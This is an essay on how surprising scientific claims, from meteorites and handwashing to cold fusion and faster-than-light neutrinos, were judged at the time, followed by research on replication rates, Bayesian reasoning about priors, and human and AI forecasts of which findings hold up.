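In April 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a short book arguing that lumps of stone and iron fall to earth from space, glowing as fireballs on the way down. He had spent three weeks in a library collecting old reports, including 18 falls that people said they had seen. Trained as a lawyer, he believed the accounts because they were so alike across countries and centuries (Marvin, 2007, *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*).

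Aristotle and Newton had both taught that space beyond the Moon held no small bodies. Stories of objects falling from the sky had also often been unreliable. People had reported rains of blood, milk and wool, and many of the "thunderstones" in collections had turned out to be fossils or prehistoric axes.

Some scholars had examined fallen stones and found another explanation. In 1768 harvesters at Lucé in France saw a stone land in a field, too hot to pick up. Three chemists from the Royal Academy of Sciences, including Antoine Lavoisier, concluded that lightning had struck an ordinary rock rich in pyrite. When a similar stone arrived from Normandy, they inferred that lightning tends to strike such rocks. They were wrong, but the academy was less dogmatic than its reputation suggests. It wrote in its published note that it was far from sure thunder had produced the stones, and it asked physicists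 to send in anything new.

More witnesses did little to persuade people who thought a whole district could share a delusion. After a fireball crossed southern France in July 1790, a mayor and his deputy signed a statement that at least 300 people had seen stones fall near Barbotan. The naturalist Jean Saint-Amans had demanded the document to show how absurd the story was, and he took it as further proof that country people would believe anything.

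Chemistry provided evidence that could not have come from a delusion. In February 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard published analyses showing that fallen stones from different countries closely resembled one another and differed from known rocks. The metal in them contained nickel, and so did several unexplained masses of iron that people had found far from any volcano. Saint-Amans read a summary, ran to his cabinet and found that he had kept a piece of the Barbotan stone, which matched Howard's description.

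On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot found that nobody there had owned such stones before that day and that the local mines and ironworks produced nothing like them. He mapped the fall as an ellipse 10 kilometres long and 4 wide. His report that July persuaded the remaining doubters that stones fall from the sky.

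Marvin describes a more gradual change of opinion than Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, which says that hardly anyone thought the stones came from space before L'Aigle and nearly everyone did afterwards. A year before L'Aigle, Howard's chemistry had already convinced leading scientists in three countries that stones fall. But until about 1860 many scientists argued that the stones formed in the air or flew out of volcanoes on the Moon, even though the discovery of the first asteroid, Ceres, in 1801 had shown that space was not empty, as the American Museum of Natural History's *Ernst Chladni and Rocks from the Sky* notes. Scientists then argued for another century about whether the stones came from the solar system or from interstellar space, until evidence about their orbits settled the question in favour of the solar system in the 1950s.

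### Childbed fever in Vienna

In late May 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant at the Vienna General Hospital, made the staff of its first maternity clinic disinfect their hands with a chlorine solution. He thought doctors who dissected corpses were carrying decaying matter from them to women in labour, and that such matter caused every case of childbed fever. Nobody yet had a germ theory of disease, so he could not explain what made the matter dangerous.

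*Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) gives the figures his contemporaries saw. From 1840 to 1846, childbed fever killed more than 7% of the mothers in the clinic. In 1848, the first full year of disinfection, it killed 1.27%, or 45 women, when about 250 would have died at the old rate.

Some critics did look at these numbers, although in the popular version of the story doctors refused to. Kadar and Croft translated an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal which objected that epidemics of childbed fever rise and fall anyway, so the drop might have had another cause. Semmelweis's own chief made the same objection.

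Semmelweis's critics had some reason to doubt that chlorine explained the fall in deaths. In the first three months of 1847, before anyone used chlorine, the death rate had already fallen to 3.2%, 1.0% and 3.6%. It rose again in October and November, after disinfection had begun, and Semmelweis traced those outbreaks to two patients with infected wounds or tumours. The first published announcement of his results also made the improvement look larger, because its baseline was April and May 1847, when 17% of the mothers died.

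A full year at 1.27% mortality is much harder to explain as luck. The hospital also had a second clinic, staffed by midwives, where far fewer women died. The authorities had once exchanged the two clinics' wards, and the first clinic's death rate remained higher in its new rooms, which is evidence against bad air in the building as the cause. Using chlorine in only some wards would have been an easy further test. Semmelweis instead experimented on rabbits, and he did not publish his own full account for more than a decade.

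Historians still argue about why doctors rejected Semmelweis's case for handwashing. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) summarises an article by Niklas Juth and a co-author, who think the evidence was good enough and that doctors rejected the idea because it did not fit accepted thinking. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), Tulodziecki argues that he was a poorer reasoner than his admirers assume. Kadar and Croft reply that her view rests on mistakes about what his theory was. The conflict with accepted thinking could also explain why doctors wanted stronger evidence, since a doctor who finds a cause far-fetched will want more than a comparison of before and after.

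Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865. Doctors later accepted his practice because of Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery, from 1867, and Louis Pasteur's identification of bacteria in women with childbed fever, in 1879. According to Lerner's *Searching for Semmelweis*, Semmelweis's work had not influenced Lister, and Lister never said that surgery owed most to Semmelweis, although an exhibition in Budapest quoted him as saying so.

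### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. He cited the matching coasts of Africa and South America, rock formations that seemed to continue across the Atlantic, traces of ancient glaciers in countries that are now hot, and fossils such as *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile found only in southern Africa and South America.

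Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. They also wanted to know what could push a continent through solid rock. Wegener suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also mistook errors in old longitude measurements for drift, and concluded that Greenland was moving west by tens of metres a year. The real movement is a few centimetres a year at most.

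In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists in particular objected to Wegener's method. He seemed to start from a grand theory and gather facts to fit it, while they valued fieldwork and considering several hypotheses at once. She disputes the usual explanation that geologists rejected the theory because it had no mechanism. They had accepted the ice ages without knowing their cause, and by about 1930 Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth might carry the continents, which is close to the modern view.

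New instruments settled the debate over continental drift long after Wegener's death in 1930. In the 1950s, physicists studying the magnetism frozen into old rocks found signs that the continents had moved. Surveys of the ocean floor then revealed magnetic stripes, which Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained in 1963 as the record of new rock spreading outwards from undersea ridges. A clear, symmetrical set of stripes from the Pacific appeared in 1966, and within about two years most geologists had changed their minds.

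### Ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a patient's stomach. He and a trainee doctor, Barry Marshall, then examined 100 patients. All 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach, also had the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. By 1983 Marshall was convinced that it was the main cause of ulcers. That year he submitted a report to an Australian conference, which rejected it but accepted 59 of the 67 submissions it received, according to Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997).

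Most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Their theory that acid caused ulcers also seemed to work. Drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, as Kimball Atwood points out on the blog Science-Based Medicine. But the ulcers usually came back when treatment stopped, which was a sign that the theory was incomplete.

Earlier bacterial theories of ulcers had also failed. In the early twentieth century, two researchers each blamed a different bacterium, and others could not reproduce their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection spread from places like the teeth and tonsils and advised surgeons to remove them. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed publications from the decade before 1954 and found that researchers had already largely abandoned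 the bacterial theory, which was correct. Many accounts instead say they abandoned it because of Eddy Palmer's 1954 study, which found no bacteria in 1,180 people.

Marshall drank the bacteria in beef broth in July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*. Thagard reports that Marshall developed gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and that it cleared up on its own. He never got an ulcer, so the experiment did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers. *Publish or perish* gives the usual, partly inaccurate version, in which nobody believed Marshall and Warren, so Marshall swallowed the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics.

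Bacteriologists also soon accepted part of the claim, that the bacterium lived in the stomach, because they could see it and grow it. Researchers found that it makes ammonia, which neutralises acid. It was harder to establish whether the bacterium caused ulcers or merely settled in people who had them. Marshall and Warren themselves wrote in 1984 that their study could not prove cause and effect.

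Clinical trials showed that eliminating the bacterium kept most ulcers from returning. In a trial that Marshall and Warren helped run, published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium and 21% of those who no longer did. Critics replied that bismuth, which some of the patients had taken, might be healing the ulcers by itself. A 1993 Austrian trial left out bismuth, and ulcers recurred in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers.

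That was eleven years after Marshall made the claim and six years after the first of these trials. Patients could fairly call that slow, but it was shorter than the lifetime of rejection people sometimes imagine. For most of those years, the doubters had a sensible question that nobody had fully answered.

### Quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. They formed a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Sharp spots indicated that the atoms were arranged in an orderly way, and according to textbooks, the atoms in any orderly solid repeat at regular intervals. But no repeating arrangement can have tenfold symmetry, for much the same reason that regular pentagons can't tile a floor.

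The mundane explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and produce a misleading pattern. Shechtman checked tiny regions of the sample for twins and found none, but his group leader asked him to leave the group, and a journal rejected his first paper. Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on chemical bonds, insisted until his death in 1994 that twinning explained the pattern.

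Shechtman's discovery was accepted sooner than one might expect from Pauling's hostility. Shechtman and three colleagues published the result in November 1984. Within weeks, the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of solids that are orderly without repeating, and other laboratories soon made their own examples. Many crystallographers trusted X-rays more than electrons and held out until 1987, when researchers in France and Japan had grown samples large enough to study with X-rays. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992, and Shechtman won the Nobel prize in 2011.

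### Four claims that failed

In 1903 the respected French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which made a faint spark look slightly brighter. The claim seemed plausible because physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, and many of them expected another invisible ray. More than 100 scientists, most of them French, reported on N-rays. But the effect depended on someone in a dark room judging tiny changes in brightness by eye, and leading physicists in Britain and Germany couldn't see it. In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread out the rays, but the experimenters went on reporting the rays at the same positions.

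The failures abroad had already made many physicists suspicious, although Wood often gets the credit for ending the affair single-handedly. The historian Mary Jo Nye, in *N-Rays* (1980), explains the episode as a product of the ordinary organisation and ambitions of French science at the time, rather than as the work of a lone crank in Blondlot.

At a press conference on 23 March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two chemists at the University of Utah, announced what became known as cold fusion. They said they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar by passing an electric current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their evidence was heat that they couldn't explain by chemistry. The objection was that the known form of this reaction releases about a trillion neutrons a second for each watt it produces, enough to endanger anyone nearby, and the chemists reported millions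 of times fewer.

Other laboratories quickly reported confirming cold fusion, but some soon retracted their claims. A team at Georgia Tech reported detecting neutrons in April and withdrew the claim within days, after finding that its detector reacted to heat. Careful attempts at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell found nothing. In November, a panel for the US Department of Energy judged the evidence unpersuasive. Thirty years later, a group of laboratories funded by Google tried again and found no sign of cold fusion.

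In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the ground from CERN, near Geneva, had reached a detector in Italy 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. This was a six-sigma result, very unlikely to be due to chance. But it conflicted with relativity and with observations of a supernova in 1987, whose neutrinos reached Earth about three hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light.

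The OPERA team asked other physicists to look for a mistake. It then repeated the measurement with shorter bursts of neutrinos and again found them arriving early, by 62 nanoseconds compared with light. In February 2012 it found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that delayed a timing signal, and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate. The team at a neighbouring detector, ICARUS, reported normal speeds in March, and by June OPERA's corrected result agreed.

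In December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could apparently build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. Chemists objected that the arsenic version of DNA's backbone should fall apart in water almost at once. The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield added on her blog that the team had not purified the DNA properly and that its growth medium contained a little phosphorus. In July 2012 two groups, one of them Redfield's, showed that the bacterium needed phosphorus and found no arsenic built into its DNA. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025. The journal did not allege misconduct but said that the experiments did not support the main conclusions, and the authors disagreed.

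### Was there a sign at the time?

The table gives a rough judgement of four features that might have separated the true claims from the false ones before anyone knew the answer.

| Claim | Did others confirm it early? | What did better measurement do? | Was there a workable mechanism? | Was there a cheap, decisive test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stones | Yes | Strengthened it | No | Yes, analysing the stones |
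| Hand disinfection | Little | Mixed | No | Yes, comparing wards |
| Continental drift | Partly | Shrank one effect, revealed others | No | No |
| Ulcer bacteria | Yes | Strengthened it | Partly | Fairly cheap, trials of antibiotics |
| Quasicrystals | Yes | Strengthened it | Soon after publication | Yes |
| N-rays | Yes, mostly in France | Removed it | It seemed so | Yes, removing the prism |
| Cold fusion | Yes, but some withdrew | Removed it | No | Fairly cheap, counting neutrons |
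| Fast neutrinos | No | Kept it, then removed it | No | No |
| Arsenic in DNA | No | Removed it | No | Yes, purifying the DNA |

Whether a claim has a plausible mechanism is a poor guide to whether it is true. Contemporaries had no mechanism they could accept for falling stones, the benefits of hand disinfection or continental drift, while N-rays, which do not exist, seemed to fit beside X-rays. A claim whose mechanism would contradict well-tested knowledge deserves more skepticism, and the physics against cold fusion deserved a lot of weight.

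Early confirmations help only if they are independent. Dozens of physicists confirmed N-rays, but they all judged faint light by eye and knew what they were supposed to see. The nickel Howard found in meteorites was much better evidence than the 300 witnesses at Barbotan because it came from a different kind of observation.

The two groups differ most in how their claims held up under better measurement, but this test could also have misled people. Better measurements reduced the estimate of Greenland's drift from metres to centimetres, though the continents do move. The neutrino result survived a careful repeat because the repeat used the same faulty cable, and better precision could not remove that shared error.

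A claimant's manner doesn't help in judging whether a claim is true. Walter Peterson, one of the gastroenterologists who doubted Marshall, told Good Morning America that Marshall came across as a zealot, but Marshall was right that bacteria cause ulcers. The OPERA physicists were cautious and open about their measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos, which turned out to be wrong.

Decisive tests were available for both the real discoveries and the false claims, so the existence of a test does little to distinguish them. The test's result is much more informative, as is the time that passes without one. Critics had good evidence against each of the four false claims within about 20 months. Continental drift went without a decisive result for more than half a century, mainly because nobody could survey the ocean floor. If many laboratories could check a claim in a week and nobody has confirmed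 it after a year, that is strong evidence against it, but a year without confirmation was almost no evidence against Wegener's claim in 1913.

These judgements were made after the outcomes were known, and hindsight makes signs look clearer than they were at the time. Nine famous cases are also far too few to establish a rule.

### Why scientists resist

The classic account is "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", published in *Science* in 1961 by the American sociologist Bernard Barber. He argued that scientists resist new ideas because of their existing theories, their views about proper method and sometimes their religion. He also argued that social position matters, because eminent scientists discount unknown ones, specialists discount outsiders, and the old discount the young. In one of his examples, the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh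 when his name was missing from it, then accepted it after learning who had written it.

Several of the nine cases fit. Marshall was young and new to his field, Wegener was a meteorologist making claims about geology, and the witnesses at Barbotan were villagers. But false claims meet the same kinds of resistance, so finding it does not show that a rejection was mistaken. Relying on existing theory is also often good reasoning, because a claim that conflicts with a lot of well-tested knowledge is less likely to be true. Barber himself wrote that the existence of resistance doesn't prove that science has more resistance than acceptance.

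In a 1972 article in *Scientific American*, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed that some discoveries are premature, meaning that nobody can connect them to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 evidence that genes are made of DNA. Most biologists thought DNA was a repetitive molecule that couldn't carry much information, so they had little idea what to do with the finding.

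Marvin applies the same idea to meteorites. She thinks Chladni narrowly escaped the fate of people who are right too early, because four widely reported falls between 1794 and 1798 gave chemists stones to analyse.

Critics have pointed out that many biologists knew and discussed Avery's work, and that some objected that a trace of protein in his samples might have been the real cause. This was an ordinary scientific doubt that further experiments could address. Using Stent's idea to judge new claims is also a problem, since a claim can be disconnected from accepted knowledge because it is early or because it is false. Stent himself gave extrasensory perception as a current example of prematurity.

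Peer review sometimes rejects excellent work. Juan Miguel Campanario, a Spanish physicist who studies peer review, systematically collected cases in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009). He described 19 future Nobel laureates whose discoveries other scientists resisted, and 24 who met resistance from journal editors or referees over work that later won them the prize.

The cases come mostly from the laureates' own recollections, and people who have been proved right may enjoy telling such stories. Other laureates may never have mentioned their rejections, so the true number could be higher. Rejection also doesn't always mean disbelief. In 1937 *Nature* rejected Hans Krebs' letter on the chemical cycle now named after him because the journal already had more letters than it could print.

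In an earlier study, published in 1996, Campanario read 205 commentaries by scientists who wrote some of the most cited papers ever published, and 22 of the commentaries, or 11%, mentioned difficulty or resistance. This is the share of successful papers that met resistance. Someone judging a rejected claim needs to know the share of resisted claims that later succeed, which can be tiny even if the 11% is right. Suppose 110 of 1,000 great papers meet resistance, and journals also reject 100,000 papers that deserve it. Then only about one in 900 resisted papers is great.

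### The missing failures

Stories of vindicated outsiders get into textbooks and prize lectures, while most people who are wrong are forgotten. Because of this selection effect, the cases people remember are not a fair sample of those that occurred.

Selective memory can greatly distort how often rejected outsiders seem to have been right. Suppose experts reject the ideas of 10,100 outsiders, of whom 100 are right. If people later remember half of those who were right and one in 1,000 of those who were wrong, 50 stories of vindication and 10 of failure will survive. A reader of all 60 might conclude that rejected outsiders are usually right, when only about 1% of them were.

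The four failures described here are also unusual, because established scientists gave each of them serious attention. Far more false claims get none, so we can learn little about how a typical rejected idea turns out by comparing Wegener with Fleischmann and Pons.

A narrower group of claims gives a somewhat fairer picture. Atwood notes on Science-Based Medicine that doctors have suspected microbes of causing many unexplained diseases. From the 1970s onwards they found bacteria that cause ulcers, Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome, and a virus that causes AIDS. They also looked for a microbe in rheumatoid arthritis, sarcoidosis and Crohn's disease, but had not found one when he wrote. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that mouth bacteria caused insanity and had patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons removed, but few people mention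 this case when they argue for keeping an open mind.

Experts can also reject a correct claim that nobody ever revives, and that error is never counted. So the famous stories show that false rejections happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common false rejections are.

John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner whose work was nearly forgotten, began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. A medical journal rejected his paper, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren's work suggested that he had been roughly right. But he never identified a bacterium, and his evidence was mainly patients' reports that they felt better.

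Atwood compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes, diet and coffee enemas. Both men relied on selected cases and testimonials, had trouble with regulators and asked for a proper trial. Gonzalez got one, for pancreatic cancer. In the results, published in 2010, patients who chose his regimen lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy. The patients were not assigned at random, but the gap was very large. In 1967 Lykoudis had asked the Greek health minister for a trial with 100 patients, half on his pills and half on the standard treatment, and had offered to become a laughing stock if it failed, but the authorities refused.

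## How often do surprising research results turn out to be true?

Published research gives a fairer sample than stories about vindicated outsiders. Scientists test many ideas and publish mostly the ones that seem to work. Other teams have since repeated large batches of the published studies, including both those that held up and those that didn't.

### Ioannidis's formula

A positive finding is a result that passes a threshold of statistical significance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test of a false idea has a 5% chance of looking positive by luck. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these with R, the odds that an idea is true before anyone tests it:

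share of positive findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + threshold)

Suppose scientists test 1,100 ideas and 100 of them are true, so R is 1 to 10. With a power of 0.8 they detect 80 of the true ideas, and 50 of the 1,000 false ones pass by luck, so 62% of the 130 findings are true. In a field where the odds are 1 to 100, the same 80 true findings come with 500 false ones, and only 14% are true. A threshold of 0.005 cuts the false findings from 500 to 50 and brings the share of true findings back to 62%.

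This calculation applies Bayes' rule to a whole field. A positive result multiplies the prior odds that a hypothesis is true by the study's power divided by its significance threshold, which is 16 here. A surprising finding starts with lower odds, so it is less likely to be true than an expected one with identical statistics.

Ioannidis then accounted for bias, which he defined as the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance because they tried several analyses and published the one that came out positive. The last column assumes a bias of 10%.

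| Odds that a tested idea is true | Threshold | True findings, no bias | True findings, 10% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.05 | 62% | 36% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.05 | 14% | 5% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.005 | 62% | 7% |

When studies are biased, the stricter threshold barely helps, because it only reduces the number of false ideas that pass by luck. Out of 10,000 false ideas, about 50 now pass by luck and 995 pass because of bias.

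The main objection concerns the word "most" in Ioannidis's title. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that many findings are false but called the proof partly circular, because the model leaves every study with little value as evidence. The formula supports this. If one false idea in ten comes out positive whatever the data, even a perfect study can multiply the odds that an idea is true by at most ten. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% true, depending on the type of study, and that most findings outside large trials would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true even without bias. The arithmetic is undisputed, but the result depends on R and the amount of bias, and Ioannidis assumed values for both.

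In some fields, few reported findings replicate consistently. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, six replicated consistently. But they mainly argue that a few repetitions can make a finding much more likely to be true. If the odds that a finding is true start at 1 to 100 and there is no bias, one positive result raises its chance of being true to 14%, and a second independent one raises it to 72%.

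### Bem's experiments on precognition

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants that seemed to show people sensing the future. In the first, 100 students guessed which of two curtains hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments had statistically significant results, and a leading psychology journal published them after ordinary peer review.

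Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues replied in the same journal. As an illustration, they put the prior probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰, low enough that no ordinary psychology experiment could make it believable. They also reanalysed Bem's data with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that average over the possible sizes of an effect. Of the ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave little evidence either way.

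Bem and two statisticians objected that this reanalysis had allowed for absurdly large effects. When they assumed small ones, the same data gave a combined Bayes factor of more than 13,000 in favour of precognition. The conclusion therefore depended on prior assumptions about both how probable precognition was and how large its effect would be. Someone who accepts the figure of 13,000 ends up almost certain of precognition if they started at 50%, but still puts its probability below one in a thousand trillion if they started at 10⁻²⁰.

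Jaynes' point about deception and error applies here too. Flexible analysis could also have produced Bem's results, and it is far more common than precognition. Believers and sceptics together designed a repeat of Bem's first experiment, which a large team published in 2023. Its 2,115 participants guessed right 49.9% of the time.

The sceptics were right to start with a low prior, but Bem's result was still a problem for psychology because he had used the field's normal methods. If those methods could produce evidence for precognition, they could also produce evidence for false ideas that sound reasonable, and nobody would have thought to check those.

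### What would a sceptic have to believe?

Reverse-Bayes analysis avoids part of the dispute over priors. It uses the result to calculate what prior someone would need to remain unconvinced, and readers then judge whether that prior is reasonable. If Bem's experiments really had a Bayes factor of 13,000, anyone whose prior for precognition was below about one in 13,000 could still think it improbable, and most physicists would find such a prior easy to defend.

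According to *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020), I. J. Good proposed reversing Bayes' theorem in 1950, but few people took it up until Robert Matthews published his Analysis of Credibility in 2001. Matthews imagines a sceptic who expects no effect and is 95% sure that the true value lies between −S and S. For a significant result with a 95% confidence interval from L to U, the sceptic can stay unconvinced only if S is no larger than

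S = (U − L)² / (4√(L × U))

*p-Values for Credibility* (2017) applies this to a trial of a steroid for sore throats, which counted how many patients were free of pain after 48 hours. The calculation uses logarithms for ratios, so the result, S = 0.60, corresponds to a ratio of 1.83. A doctor who doubted beforehand that the drug could change the chance of recovery by a factor of more than 1.83 can remain unconvinced, and many sensible doctors would have that doubt about any sore throat remedy. If a much larger trial had put the ratio between 1.20 and 1.43, the limit would be only 1.03, and to remain unconvinced, a sceptic would have needed to believe beforehand that the drug did almost nothing.

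Often there is no earlier evidence about a finding to compare with the sceptic's range. Matthews calls such a finding intrinsically credible if its estimated effect falls outside that range. The sore throat result, a ratio of about 1.3, falls inside it. The statistician Leonhard Held builds on this idea in *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018) to support a stricter threshold for significance.

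However, the method assumes the reported numbers are real, so a made-up trial with a tiny p-value, like the one in the bixonimania preprint, could easily pass.

### Repeating the studies

Since 2015, several large projects have repeated published studies to see how many hold up.

| Project | What it repeated | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 findings published in three journals in 2008 | 39% |
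| Experimental economics, 2016 | 18 laboratory experiments from two leading journals | 61% |
| Social science, 2018 | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments on animals and human cells | Fewer than half |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 49% |
| Health behaviour, 2026 | 41 claims | 46% |

The psychology and cancer figures come from The New York Times (2026). The 39% is the share of repeats that the replicating teams judged successful, while 36% of the repeats were statistically significant. The health figure comes from the Center for Open Science, the American non-profit that coordinated the replications in SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA.

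SCORE is the broadest of these projects. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew on papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. When replicated, about 49% of the papers gave a significant result in the same direction, and about 10% gave one in the opposite direction. The typical correlation shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Across 13 definitions of success, including one based on Held's reverse-Bayes work, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

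Replication failures don't show that half of published findings are false, because a true finding can also fail to replicate. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has only a 10–25% chance of reaching significance again in a study of the same size. The paper attributes this to low power. Small studies of small effects reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, which is unlikely to happen again in the replication. In experimental economics, one failed replication of such a finding raises the probability that the effect is close to zero from 16% to 21%, while one success lowers it to 2%. Failures in SCORE are stronger evidence than that because its replications were usually larger than the originals.

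A success doesn't prove a claim either, since the repeat can share the original's flaw, as the second neutrino measurement at OPERA did.

Members of the 2015 psychology project rated how surprising each original finding was, and the more surprising ones replicated less often, though the correlation was weak (about −0.24). Vu and Faridani's estimates for *Nature* and *Science*, journals known for striking results, are consistent with this. They estimate a 76% probability that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has almost no effect behind it, compared with 16% in economics. Yet 13 of the 21 *Nature* and *Science* experiments replicated, probably because many had p-values far below 0.05. A third had p-values of 0.0001 or less.

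So a striking claim with borderline statistics is unlikely to hold up, but one with very strong statistics may well do so. These rates aren't base rates for what users tell an assistant, because a journal's editors and referees had already accepted every claim in the table.

### Forecasting which results hold up

People can partly tell which findings will replicate. SCORE tested two forecasting methods on the same 37 replications. In one, participants traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, and the final price served as the forecast. In the other, small groups discussed each claim and estimated how likely it was to replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that the markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%. Both methods rated a claim that replicated above one that didn't about 76%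 of the time. That corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1.0, which is useful, but the ratings of the two kinds of claims still overlap a lot.

Much of this skill may come from reading the statistics. Vu and Faridani built a forecast from p-values alone and compared it with market prices for 70 replicated studies. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Their model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The markets were also too optimistic. At least on average, the traders' knowledge of the topics added little to the information in the p-values.

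Machines did worse at first. SCORE funded three AI systems, which their developers designed to predict what human experts would say. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems came modestly close to the pattern of experts' judgements but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

Later systems improved. In a public contest run by the Center for Open Science, teams submitted automated forecasts for claims whose replication results they had not seen.

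| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | Replication rate, top-rated fifth of claims | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | About 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Before the second round, the organisers released the first round's outcomes, which teams could use for training. The third round switched from SCORE claims to health behaviour, and the forecasts became overconfident, though they still ranked the claims fairly well. These figures slightly overstate the teams' performance because they use each team's best model, chosen after the results were known. The Center for Open Science wants Brier scores consistently below 0.20 for automated forecasts to be a practical way to assess research.

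Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, let people trade in markets alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. On 30 SCORE results that were still unpublished, the mixed markets matched or beat the software alone in most fields, but not in marketing or education.

### Does a model's sense of plausibility carry information?

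A language model may "predict" a famous result because the result was in its training data, so the useful tests involve results that appeared after training. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models got 14–26% right and human experts about 20%. Scores were low partly because many questions required a number or a written explanation.

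The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right around 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. Such a model's predictions carry some information about what is plausible, but its ratings don't show when those predictions are reliable, which is a problem for an assistant judging a claimed discovery. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced.

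A test of current models gives a better picture, though in a narrower field. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Models had proposed the changes, half meant to help and half meant to hurt. The five models predicted each changed program's score before it was run. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 76% and the weakest model, Kimi K3, 69%. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Nobody had run these experiments before, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

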